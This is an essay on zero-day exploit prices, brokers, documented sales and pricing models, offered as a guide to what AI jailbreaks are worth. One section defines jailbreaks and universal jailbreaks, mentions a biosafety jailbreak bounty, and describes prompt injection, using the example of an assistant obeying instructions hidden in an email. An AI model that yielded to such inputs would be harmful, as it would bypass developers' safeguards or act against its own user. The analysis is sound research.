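# Zero-day exploit prices as a guide to the value of AI jailbreaks

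## How exploits are bought, and what a jailbreak is

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed. Governments, spyware companies and criminals pay for code that uses such flaws, called exploits, and some of the firms that buy and resell exploits publish the prices they offer. Offers for a way into an iPhone run to millions of dollars. AI models have a weakness that looks rather similar. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with making a biological weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. All users of a given model use copies of the same system, so one jailbreak may work on every copy, and the most popular models have hundreds of millions of users. The question is whether such a jailbreak is worth as much as an iPhone exploit.

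The exploit trade goes back to about 2000 and has established practices, so it is a natural place to look when estimating the value of AI jailbreaks. Outsiders tend to confuse its terms.

### Flaw, exploit, chain, access

"The price of an iPhone bug" can mean the price of any of four different things. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that most of the confusion about this market comes from people conflating them.

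A flaw is a mistake in the code or the hardware, and most flaws are no use to an attacker. RAND, an American research institute, studied about 200 exploits in its 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Developers' estimates of how many of the crashes they triggered led to anything usable ranged from half a percent to 50 percent.

An exploit is working code or input that uses a flaw to gain something the system should refuse. According to RAND, sellers of exploits earn more than people who only find flaws, because the buyer is also paying for a guarantee that the exploit works. Estimates of the labour involved differ widely. RAND's data give a median of 22 days, while *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government, gives six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. The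 figures differ partly because RAND counts only the time after the flaw has been found, and finding it usually takes longer than writing the exploit. Vendors have also made their products harder to break since RAND collected its data.

That hardening makes exploit chains important. A chain is several exploits combined to take full control of a device. A modern browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off area with few permissions, so an attacker who gets into the browser still needs another exploit to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps more after that. DeSombre Bernsen reports that by 2025 an attacker often needed a chain to achieve anything against a modern business system. The exploits in a chain have to work together, and a firm that holds most of a chain may try to buy the missing part. The multi-million-dollar iPhone offers are for whole chains.

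The final customer wants access to someone's messages, location or files. Some companies sell that access directly as a service, which includes the exploits and a promise to keep the product working for a set period. The best-known example is Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Ellis gives a clearer example, the Chinese contractor i-Soon, which according to a US indictment charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, whatever flaw or trick it used.

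### Who buys

RAND sorts the market by who receives the flaw first. The flaw goes to the vendor in the white market, to a government or one of its contractors in the gray market, and to a criminal in the black market. These categories do not exactly match legal status, since many gray-market sellers operate legally.

Vendors pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, so that they can fix their products. They need only enough evidence to reproduce the problem, which is much less than a finished exploit. Some security companies also buy flaws for defence. The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018) describes one such programme, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which pays less than other buyers, always informs the manufacturer, and uses what it learns in Trend Micro's own products.

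Governments mostly want to get into a particular target undetected and stay there. Some order an exploit for a specific program in a specific configuration. RAND's interviewees said others name the target and let the seller decide how to get in. Governments are hard for sellers to reach, because a seller generally needs an existing government contract or an acquaintance in the right office.

That awkwardness creates business for brokers, the firms or people who buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Some brokers only arrange the sale for a fee. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who tend to deal in single components, from resellers, who repackage whole products with training and support. An exploit can pass through several brokers before anyone uses it, so the last buyer may not know who wrote it. It is hard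 to say how much of the trade goes through brokers. In 2017 RAND heard that developers preferred to deal with customers directly, and one former broker saw no future in the job. In interviews held in late 2025, Roberts and colleagues still found brokers matching buyers with sellers in a business that depends on reputation and word of mouth.

Spyware firms both buy and sell exploits. They can use one exploit chain for many customers, which spreads its cost, but a single patch can then break the product for all of them. They therefore need a steady supply of exploits, which they do not always get. Many exploit vendors would sell only to governments, which left the Italian spyware company Hacking Team with small or unproven suppliers for much of its history.

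Criminals want to make money, so a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, will take a stolen password as readily as a zero-day if both give access to the same network. In *Shopping For Zero-Days* (Greenberg, 2012), a broker known as "the Grugq" said that the Russian mafia paid very little and that a flaw sold to it would soon stop working. He sold to Western governments, so he had some reason to disparage competing buyers.

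### One sale, step by step

Exploit sales rarely leave a public record. The main exception is Hacking Team, whose emails leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used them to reconstruct what the company bought and on what terms. One purchase from 2014 shows how a broker sale usually goes.

The broker was Netragard, an American security consultancy. It emailed its clients lists of exploits that researchers had submitted, each under a code name. Netragard said it served only buyers in the United States, and Hacking Team dealt with it through an American representative, with Netragard's knowledge. In June 2014 Hacking Team became interested in STARLIGHT-MULHERN, an exploit for the PDF viewer Adobe Reader. The asking price was $100,000, and Hacking Team paid $80,500. The lower price may not be a discount, because the sale seems to have left out an optional exploit for escaping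 the sandbox.

In an offer of this kind, the seller has to tell the buyer what the exploit does without revealing how, so the seller commits to a specification. *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, a 2019 conference talk by Shwartz, a former broker, lists what goes into it, including the versions of the product the exploit works on, how reliably it works and how long it takes to run.

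The buyer then tests the exploit. Shwartz says this period is normally 14 days, with up to 7 more if questions come up, and the buyer can back out of the purchase if the exploit does not match the specification. Hacking Team's testers found that STARLIGHT-MULHERN failed on the 64-bit version of Windows 8.1. Netragard reminded them that the specification had never promised Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000, but Hacking Team does not appear to have accepted.

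The seller takes a risk by handing over working code for testing before being paid, and Shwartz is emphatic that buyers never pay in advance. The buyer also takes a risk, because the seller could supply the same exploit to someone else or tell the vendor. Much of the trade therefore depends on reputation. Barth reports in *Selling zero-days to governments takes some business savvy, says former bug broker* that Shwartz advised sellers with a good flaw but an unreliable exploit to admit the problem, since a buyer who knows will often still pay the full price or close to it.

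Under Netragard's contract, the buyer paid prices of up to $40,000 in a single payment after a month. For higher prices, the buyer paid half, then a quarter, then the last quarter, and owed only a proportionate share if the vendor fixed the flaw before the payments were complete. For a price of $80,500, the instalments would be $40,250 and then two of $20,125. Adobe fixed this flaw in May 2015, eleven months after Hacking Team first showed interest, by which time the buyer had presumably paid all the instalments.

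Staged payment is a kind of warranty, because the seller shares the loss if the exploit soon stops working. A seller can also offer a replacement. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold to Hacking Team without a broker, supplied an exploit for Adobe's Flash player in April 2015. When a patch disabled it within a month, he sent another one free. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2026) describes contracts from 2022 to 2025 in which a Russian broker agreed to pay an initial sum and then periodic sums for support. These terms resemble earlier staged payments, though the case is unusual because the seller had stolen the exploits from his employer.

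Finally, the broker takes a cut. The Grugq took 15 percent of the seller's money. Shwartz's firm, Q-recon, charged the buyer instead, adding 15 percent for governments and 17 percent for companies. On a price of $100,000, the Grugq's seller would keep $85,000, while Shwartz's seller would keep the whole sum and a government would pay $115,000. Both men were describing their own fees, and nobody has published a wider survey. Other brokers buy the exploit outright and resell it, so the seller never sees the margin. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000 that could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. The two brokers' declared fees of 15 to 17 percent are therefore a poor guide to the total mark-up along a chain of middlemen.

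### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Before AI companies used the word "jailbreak", iPhone owners used it for removing Apple's restrictions from their own phones. The tools that did this were real exploits, which government agencies would have liked to buy. In AI, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The safeguards include the model's training and, often, separate filters that check its inputs and outputs.

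A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, whereas some jailbreaks get one forbidden answer and fail on the next question. How wide the range must be depends on who is defining the term. OpenAI runs a private bounty programme that tests universal jailbreaks on a fixed biosafety challenge, with smaller awards possible for partial success (OpenAI, 2026). A jailbreak that passed would be universal for that challenge, but it might fail to get help with breaking into computers, or fail on another company's model.

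Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the two are often confused. The attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, and the assistant follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in one of the messages.

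Exploits and jailbreaks also differ in who the attacker and victim are. When a spy agency uses an exploit on a phone, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the phone's owner, who probably never finds out. In prompt injection, too, an outsider attacks the user, by planting text that the user's assistant obeys. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and he gets around the developer's rules. If anyone is harmed, it is usually a third person against whom he uses the model's help, and that person may never have used an AI model. A jailbreak may also have no victim, since some people jailbreak models out of curiosity or to test them.

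### The range a price can fall in

Sellers will not go on making exploits for less than it costs to make them, and buyers will not pay more than an exploit is worth to them. A price therefore lies somewhere between the two:

cost to the seller ≤ price ≤ worth to the buyer

The seller's cost includes wages, test equipment and months of searching, as well as work that never sells (one group told RAND that about half of its finished exploits went unsold). That money is already spent once an exploit exists, so the seller's minimum in any single negotiation is the next best offer, which might be a bounty. In the longer run, cost sets the minimum, because researchers who cannot cover it find other work. The upper limit is what the exploit is worth to the buyer, which depends on substitutes, meaning other ways of reaching the same end. An agency that could get the same messages with a stolen password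 has little reason to pay more for an exploit than the password would cost.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, also keep production cost apart from price. They write the price of a security product as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X exclusivity and operational constraints, R legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. Nobody can compute a price from this, and Pesoli and colleagues do not try. It is a list of what to look for, and production cost is not on it. Cost comes in indirectly, by limiting how many exploits there are to sell.

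Where a price falls within the range depends on bargaining and on what each side knows. After arranging the sale of an iPhone exploit in 2012, the Grugq suspected he had asked too little, because "the client was too happy". If he was right, the exploit was worth more to the client than the price alone could show. Exploits for whole categories of product may sell near the bottom of their range. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet, as "significantly underpriced" for the access they give.

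A completed sale shows that the buyer valued the exploit at no less than the price. A low price is much weaker evidence of the exploit's worth, because the exploit may have been easy to make or several people may have been selling similar ones. Harm to people outside the sale, such as a journalist whose phone a government reads, affects the price only if it changes what the buyer will pay or what the seller is willing to do.

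## Advertised prices and what sellers were paid

Nearly all the famous exploit prices are advertised prices, meaning the most a broker says it will pay. Brokers post them on websites and social media to attract researchers. Sale prices are much harder to find, because they become public only when somebody leaks a company's emails, faces trial or decides to discuss a sale. Advertised prices can be far higher than what sellers receive. Brokers have advertised as much as $20 million for an exploit that gives access to a phone, while the best-documented recent seller, Peter Williams, agreed to at most $2 million and seems to have received much less.

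### The price lists

The first widely read price list was a journalist's estimate. Greenberg's 2012 *Forbes* article included a chart of estimated prices for exploits in nine kinds of software. The lowest were for Adobe Reader, at $5,000 to $30,000, and the highest were for the iPhone, at $100,000 to $250,000. The figures assumed that the exploit worked on the newest version, was sold exclusively, and was not reported to the vendor.

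Zerodium, whose founders came from the French exploit company Vupen, published a price chart in November 2015. It was the first company to publish a full one, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026). Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, started a programme in 2018. Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, has traded since 2021 and says it sells only to customers outside NATO. The newest broker, Advance Security Solutions, operates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan. It started in 2025 with offers of up to $20 million, according to *Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026).

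| Date | Who published the price | iPhone | Android | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | *Forbes* (estimate) | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | Never updated |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | up to $500,000 | up to $100,000 | Raised in steps |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | up to $2 million | up to $2.5 million | Historical by 2026 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | up to $3 million | up to $3 million | Replaced in 2024 |
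| September 2023 | Operation Zero | up to $20 million | up to $20 million | Reportedly $2.5 million by August 2025; US sanctions in 2026 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | Still public in early 2026 |
| 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | up to $20 million | up to $20 million | US sanctions in 2026 |

Some of the rise in prices reflects demand for exploits that are harder to produce. Zerodium's 2015 offer was for a remote takeover in general, whereas the top offers from 2019 onwards are for zero-click chains, which take over a phone without its owner doing anything. Why prices differ between platforms, and why Android overtook the iPhone in 2019, is a separate question from how far to trust the figures.

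Few of these lists are still live offers. TrendAI reviewed the public price lists in early 2026 and treated Crowdfense's 2024 prices as current and Zerodium's as historical. TrendAI runs a bounty programme that competes with brokers for researchers, but that hardly matters here because it was copying published prices. Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions have been off limits to Americans since February 2026. Crowdfense's list is therefore the best remaining guide to what a broker now says it will pay.

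Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) found in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* that the maximum prices brokers published rose by about 44 percent a year, a rate at which prices double in a little under two years. This figure is based on offers, so the rise could reflect brokers wanting more publicity just as easily as a real change in what exploits sell for.

The iPhone figures give a rough check if each broker is compared only with itself. Zerodium's offer rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in January 2019, about 55 percent a year. Crowdfense's rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, about 18 percent a year. At 44 percent a year, it would have passed $18 million. Two brokers and one product are limited evidence, but they suggest that the fast growth happened in the 2010s and should not be projected forward.

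Operation Zero's offers fell from $20 million to $2.5 million in two years, during which Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain. A cut of almost nine tenths is hard to explain by changes in the market. The smaller offer may have been for something less ambitious, but more likely the $20 million offer was mostly publicity.

### Sales from 2005 to 2015

Charlie Miller, an American security researcher, wrote one of the first public accounts of selling an exploit to a government. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), he described offering a Linux exploit to several US agencies. One offered him $10,000, which he turned down. Another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. It didn't, and Miller settled for $50,000.

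So two agencies of the same government differed by a factor of eight on the price of the same exploit. Miller had no price list and no way of knowing which agency was closer to the usual price. The episode is old and the sum is small by today's standards, but it is a useful warning that the price in any single sale partly reflects whom the seller happened to know.

In 2012, the Grugq brokered an iPhone exploit sale to a US government contractor for $250,000, and afterward thought he had asked too little. After his 15 percent commission, the developer would have kept $212,500. The price matches the top of the iPhone range in Greenberg's chart, but this is weak evidence that the chart is accurate, because the sale and the chart appeared in the same article and the Grugq was one of its main sources.

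Hacking Team's leaked emails are better evidence, because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Tsyrklevich's reconstruction gives several prices besides the $80,500 for the Adobe Reader exploit. Vitaliy Toropov, the Russian freelancer, sold the company three Adobe Flash Player exploits between 2013 and 2015, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. None of these sales was exclusive, so he could sell the same exploits to others. A broker called Vulnerabilities Brokerage International sold Hacking Team an exclusive exploit for gaining full control of a Windows machine from a limited account. The broker first asked for $150,000 and accepted $95,000.

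These sales can be set against the public figures of the time, and the result is more mixed than the usual story of inflated offers:

| Exploit | Hacking Team paid | *Forbes* chart, 2012 | Zerodium's maximum, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | $39,000–45,000 | $40,000–100,000 | $80,000 |
| Adobe Reader | $80,500 | $5,000–30,000 | $80,000 |
| Windows | $95,000 | $60,000–120,000 | – |

Hacking Team paid about half as much for Flash exploits as Zerodium later advertised. This is roughly as expected, since Zerodium wanted an exploit that also escaped the sandbox. But Hacking Team paid as much for an Adobe Reader exploit as Zerodium's maximum, and several times the *Forbes* estimate, even though the exploit it bought apparently did not escape the sandbox.

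One reason for the difference is that Zerodium's list shows what a researcher might receive from a broker, while the $80,500 is what a customer paid a broker, Netragard, which kept a share. Toropov sold directly to Hacking Team, so his sales are the fairer comparison with Zerodium's list.

### What Peter Williams received

The most recent sales on record were made by Williams, an Australian executive at Trenchant who later became its general manager. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor". He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025, and a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026.

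*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter Zero Day, 2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports three of the contract prices from court papers. The first, in April 2022, was about $240,000. Williams signed a $2 million contract on 4 December 2023. In June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft, he signed another for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and two later payments of $100,000 each.

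He made a separate contract for each of the eight tools and was promised slightly more than $4 million in total. One sale accounted for about half of that. Subtracting the three known prices leaves roughly $1.26 million for the other five tools, or about $250,000 each. The average across all eight contracts was about $500,000, but only the last contract was close to that figure.

He was actually paid much less. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia puts the amount at $1.3 million. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) gives the same total for all eight exploits, an average of $162,500 each. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court papers refer to upfront payments of more than $1.3 million, so he may have received other money.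 The Treasury refers only to "millions of dollars" in cryptocurrency, so the $162,500 is best read as a low estimate.

Staged payment probably explains much of the shortfall, because Operation Zero owed the later sums only if the code kept working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. If $1.3 million is the total, at least $300,000 of it came from the June 2025 contract, and the $2 million contract brought in at most $1 million. The broker may have withheld the rest because a tool stopped working, or payments may still have been outstanding when Williams confessed in August 2025; the public papers do not show which. In either case, the $2 million contract price was also only the most the seller could receive.

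Prosecutors linked the $2 million contract to an advertised price. CyberScoop reported that a prosecutor at the plea hearing read out a social media post that matches Operation Zero's of September 2023, and the court papers describe the contract as consistent with that public offer. This is only weak confirmation, because the post offered $200,000 to $20 million for mobile exploits, a range that would include almost any price for a phone exploit.

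A third set of figures concerns what the tools were worth to their owner. Williams told the FBI that Trenchant lost about $35 million on two of the eight tools, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that amount. The court ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The companies' evidence of their losses is sealed.

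The $35 million figure reflects what the tools were worth to Trenchant, while the $1.3 million is what Williams received for them. Trenchant could sell a secret tool to several allied governments and keep supporting it for as long as it worked, and it stood to lose that income once the tool reached a Russian broker. Operation Zero was buying code from an anonymous stranger and still had to find customers for it. US officials say it resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold.

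On the day of the sentencing, the United States sanctioned the buyer, Operation Zero. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026) also announced sanctions against its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. Americans may not normally do business with any of them, and their property in the United States is frozen. The State Department acted at the same time under a trade-secret theft law that the government had never used before.

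According to the Treasury's statement, the sanctioned companies include Advance Security Solutions, whose founder, Azizjon Mamashoyev, had earlier worked with Operation Zero. The two $20 million offers therefore come from people who knew each other's business and are hardly independent evidence of market prices. The Treasury also said that Operation Zero had tried to develop ways of extracting personal data that people type into AI applications such as chatbots. At least one exploit broker has taken an interest in AI systems, but it wanted users' data, which a jailbreak would not have supplied.

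### Why offers run above sales

Dividing Operation Zero's $20 million by Williams's $162,500 gives a ratio of 123 to 1. This is a poor measure of the gap between advertised and paid prices because it compares the price of the best possible phone exploit chain with the average for eight unnamed components.

Much of the gap between advertised prices and what sellers were paid comes from what the buyer specifies. An advertised maximum is for a complete exploit that works reliably on the current version without the victim's help. Crowdfense's list shows how much the price falls when something is missing. It offers $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain that needs no action by the victim, but $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a chain through Apple's browser, Safari, that needs one click. It offers $1 million for a Windows chain that needs no action by the victim, but a seller who has only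 the part that turns limited access into full control is offered $100,000, before any bargaining.

Both US press releases describe what Williams sold as "components". Court papers do not name the products, so nobody outside the case can look up what an honest seller would have been offered for them. If most of the eight products were parts of exploit chains, prices of around $250,000 would not be surprising, even from a broker that intended to honor its $20 million offer.

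A high price also works as advertising. An offer of "up to $20 million" commits the broker to nothing, costs nothing to post and gets into the news. Even if no one ever claims the full amount, the offer can attract a researcher with something worth $200,000. New brokers probably gain the most, because they have no record of paying on time and a large number gets them noticed quickly. Advance Security Solutions advertised its $20 million price in its first year.

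Still, a broker can exaggerate its prices only so far, because it depends on repeat sellers and word would spread if it never paid anything near the advertised amounts. Crowdfense has more reputation to lose than a company that has just opened, which is a reason to take $5 million to $7 million more seriously than $20 million. This doesn't prove that anyone has received such a sum.

Stolen goods should also sell for less. Williams could not explain where his exploits came from, and the customers who would normally pay the most for Trenchant's tools already bought from Trenchant. The exploits had cost him nothing to make, so he would profit at any price. This weakened his bargaining position, but it is impossible to say how much it lowered his prices without knowing what he sold. The $2 million contract suggests that Operation Zero was willing to pay a large sum for at least one item.

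A broker's list gives the prices at which it buys, and it has to sell for more than that, whether to one customer or to several. An advertised price can therefore understate what a government will pay, even when it overstates what a researcher will receive. For someone deciding whether to look for flaws, the overstatement is the error that matters.

### Whose sales become public

Every sale above became public because something unusual happened. Miller chose to publish. The Grugq talked to a reporter and posed for a photograph, which most brokers would consider reckless. Hackers broke into Hacking Team. Williams was a thief, and his case went to court. The routine sales that an established company makes to its own government under a secrecy agreement don't become public in these ways.

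Sophia D'Antoine, the founder of the security company Margin Research, told the Atlantic Council that brokers such as Zerodium could operate as they did because government customers appreciated the lack of transparency. She said agencies had historically preferred to have as little as possible to do with the people who wrote exploits. When a broker keeps the two sides apart, neither learns what price the other agreed to.

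Gaps in the record probably make prices at the top of the market look lower than they are. Many of the better suppliers would not deal with Hacking Team, and its purchases with known prices were exploits for desktop software such as Flash and Adobe Reader. Its emails also stop in 2015, before the steepest rise in prices for phone exploits. Williams sold under the handicaps already described. Neither case is much evidence of what a Western agency pays a trusted contractor for a complete iPhone chain. That price could well be several million dollars, but this is an inference from offers, the difficulty of the work and what people in the trade say, and none of the sales above comes close to $5 million.

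### Asking prices on criminal forums

Criminals who sell exploits on forums have to advertise to strangers, so outsiders can count the advertisements. These give asking prices, and sellers may accept less, just as Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked for $150,000 and took $95,000. The advertised exploits may also not exist.

BetaNews' *Uncovering the market in vulnerability exploits* (2023) describes listings from the first half of 2023 collected by the security company Flashpoint. Its most expensive examples are an exploit for the online-shop software Adobe Commerce at $30,000 and one for the file-sharing service Citrix ShareFile at $25,000. An exploit for gaining higher privileges on Windows was listed at $8,000 as a finished program or $13,000 as source code, which the buyer could alter. At least some of these were not zero-days. The Adobe Commerce flaw had been public since February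 2022, and the exploit would have worked only against shops that had not updated.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found higher prices. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that Kaspersky counted 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, half of them for zero-days or for flaws that had only just become public. Exploits that let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine averaged about $100,000, and those that raise an attacker's privileges averaged about $60,000. These averages are uncertain because, as EngineerIT notes, they come from just over 20 of the listings and some of the offers may be repeats. Kaspersky also warned that scams are common.

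The criminal sellers' average asking price of $100,000 is close to what Crowdfense, a broker that serves governments, offers for some exploits against ordinary business products. It lists prices of up to $100,000 for remote exploits against network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and several other makers. The offers in the millions are for phones, browsers and complete takeovers of Windows.

The latest count is by BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, which studied forum advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that Microsoft products made up 32 percent of the offers. WordPress, the software behind many websites, made up 15 percent, and nearly all of those offers were for third-party add-ons. Fortinet and Linux had 7 percent each, Google's services 5 percent and Apple's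 macOS 2 percent. The iPhone is not among the leading categories. That fits the needs of ransomware gangs, which make their money from company networks.

Some of the deals closed in less than six hours. Such quick sales suggest that buyers were waiting for such exploits and found the prices acceptable, although a closed advertisement does not show what anyone paid. Sellers in only a quarter of the listings claimed that the exploit worked on the current version of the product. BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation that the exploits worked as advertised.

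CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the flaws criminals put up for sale never received a public description. Most of those exploits may have been real and stayed secret, in which case the buyers got something that lasted. Or many of the flaws may never have existed. The percentage doesn't show which is true, and if a flaw was invented, its asking price is no evidence of what a real exploit is worth.

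## How a platform's reach affects the price

Brokers that sell to governments offer millions of dollars for a way into a phone and at most about $100,000 for a way into a firewall. One possible explanation is that far more people own phones, and prices rise with a product's installed base, which is the number of devices, users or deployments that run it. Zerodium has said something similar, that payouts "depend on the popularity and security level" of the product, as well as on the quality of the exploit (Paganini, 2019, *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*).

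Ranking web browsers by exploit price gives roughly the same order as ranking them by number of users. The same isn't true of phones and computers, which suggests that popularity doesn't account for most of the price.

### Prices and user numbers on one list

Crowdfense's 2024 list suits this test because a single buyer set all the prices. The user numbers are harder to compare because they come from different sources and don't all measure the same thing. Apple (2026) reports more than 2.5 billion active devices, but that includes Macs and its other products. For iPhones alone, Cult of Mac's *1 in 4 smartphones active worldwide is an iPhone* cites a total above 1 billion from the research firm Counterpoint. Google's *The Android Show* (2025) claims more than 3 billion active Android devices, and Windows Latest's *Windows 11 1.6 billion devices* (2026) reports Microsoft's count of PCs that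 use Windows each month. For browsers, the closest substitute for a user count is each one's share of web traffic, which comes from TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) and *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026).

| Product and type of exploit | Crowdfense's offer | Installed base |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | over 1 billion phones |
| Android, zero-click chain | $5 million | over 3 billion devices |
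| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | 67.9% of desktop web traffic |
| Windows, zero-click chain | $1 million | 1.6 billion PCs |
| WordPress, remote exploit | $500,000 | – |
| Firefox, full chain | $300,000 | 7.4% of desktop web traffic |
| Cisco equipment, remote exploit | $100,000 | – |
| D-Link routers, remote exploit | $50,000 | – |

The last column has gaps because a single total for these products would be a poor measure of what the buyer gets. WordPress runs on websites whose traffic can range from a few visitors to millions. Cisco and D-Link each make many kinds of equipment, and one exploit usually works on only some of them. For a sense of scale, TrendAI cites about 33,000 installations worldwide of Ivanti Connect Secure, which companies use to let staff log in remotely. Crowdfense lists Ivanti but publishes no price for it.

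The idea that wider reach raises the price fits the three operating systems worst. Android runs on up to three times as many devices as iOS, but an Android exploit is priced the same or lower. Windows also runs on more machines than iOS, yet a Windows exploit chain is worth at most a fifth as much as an iPhone chain. Crowdfense's offers work out to roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per million iPhones, $1,700 per million Android devices and $600 per million Windows PCs. If an Ivanti exploit fetched $100,000, as one for Cisco equipment can, the price would be about $3 per installation, or $3 million per million installations.

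These calculations are crude because an exploit seldom works on every device in the installed base. Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, so an Android exploit may reach far fewer than 3 billion devices. But that correction would have to be very large to support the idea, and it wouldn't help with Windows.

The browsers fit better. Chrome has about nine times Firefox's share of desktop traffic, and an exploit for it is priced five times as high. Neowin's *Google Chrome continues crushing other browsers, reaches new all-time high* (2025) cites figures from another traffic counter, StatCounter, that put Chrome's lead closer to fifteen to one. By either measure, the price rises with use, but less than proportionally. Both browsers do the same job on the same computers, so this is the cleanest comparison on the list. But Chrome may also be harder to break, and the list gives no way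 to separate that effect from the effect of popularity.

Crowdfense offers more for a chain through Chrome on a phone than on a desktop computer, even though Chrome's share of traffic is almost the same on both, at about 68 and 69 percent. It offers $2 million to $3 million for a one-click chain on a phone and $1.5 million for a chain on a desktop. The phone chain may be more work, but a government buyer will also pay for access to a device that goes everywhere with its owner and holds most of the owner's messages.

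Zerodium's older price lists did not always offer more for platforms with more users. In 2015, according to SecurityWeek, it offered up to $100,000 for a remote takeover of an Android phone and the same amount for Windows Phone, which had far fewer users. Zerodium also offered the same maximum for running code in Tor Browser as in Chrome. Tor Browser, which hides its users' location and identity, has always had far fewer users than Chrome, but some of them are of great interest to police and intelligence agencies.

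### Two kinds of buyer

The Tor Browser price makes sense if the buyer has particular people in mind. A simple model shows how. Suppose an agency wants to get into the phones of K people it has already chosen, and access to each is worth v dollars. A share s of them use a given platform. An exploit for that platform is then worth

s × K × v

to the agency. The figures here are made up for illustration. With 20 targets, $500,000 for each and 60 percent of them on iPhones, an iPhone exploit is worth 0.6 × 20 × $500,000 = $6 million. If Apple then sells another 500 million iPhones to people who are not on the agency's list, the exploit is still worth $6 million. If three of the 20 targets switch to Android, it loses $1.5 million of its value.

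The same agency would value an Android exploit at $4 million, because only eight of its targets use Android, even though Android has far more users worldwide. If its targets owned iPhones at the worldwide rate of about one in four, the iPhone exploit would be worth $2.5 million and the Android one $7.5 million. One possible explanation for Crowdfense's prices is therefore that the people governments spy on own iPhones more often than average. That seems plausible for diplomats, executives and politicians in rich countries, but nobody has published figures on the phones of surveillance targets. Another possible explanation is that the iPhone is harder to break into.

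The model also helps explain the low Windows price. A target who owns a Windows laptop nearly always owns a phone too. An agency that can already read the phone gains less from the laptop, so v is smaller for the second device than for the first.

Reach does affect the price when the buyer is a broker or a spyware company with many customers. Such a firm doesn't know whom its customers will want to watch next year, so it has to estimate s, and the share of people in the relevant countries who use the platform is a reasonable estimate. Popularity matters to these firms as a forecast of where the targets will be, so ten thousand extra users in a foreign ministry would still affect the price more than ten million extra teenagers.

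A mass attacker has no list and wants as many machines as possible, for example to steal bank passwords. For this buyer, an exploit is worth

installations × fraction compromised × average yield

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a product has 1 million installations, the attacker gets into 1 percent of them, and each victim yields $50 on average. The exploit is worth 10,000 × $50 = $500,000. With 2 million installations, it is worth $1 million. In this case price does follow installed base, at least the price a buyer could afford to pay.

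Defenders think more like the mass attacker, because they have to protect everybody. TrendAI's bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative, lists breadth of deployment among the factors that decide its payments. The offers in the millions come from brokers whose government customers mostly resemble the agency with 20 names. Ransomware gangs are somewhere in between. They need a fair number of victims, but one company that can pay a large ransom is worth more to them than many home computers.

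Both formulas give only the most a buyer would pay. How close the price gets to that depends on how many people can supply the exploit.

### How Android overtook the iPhone

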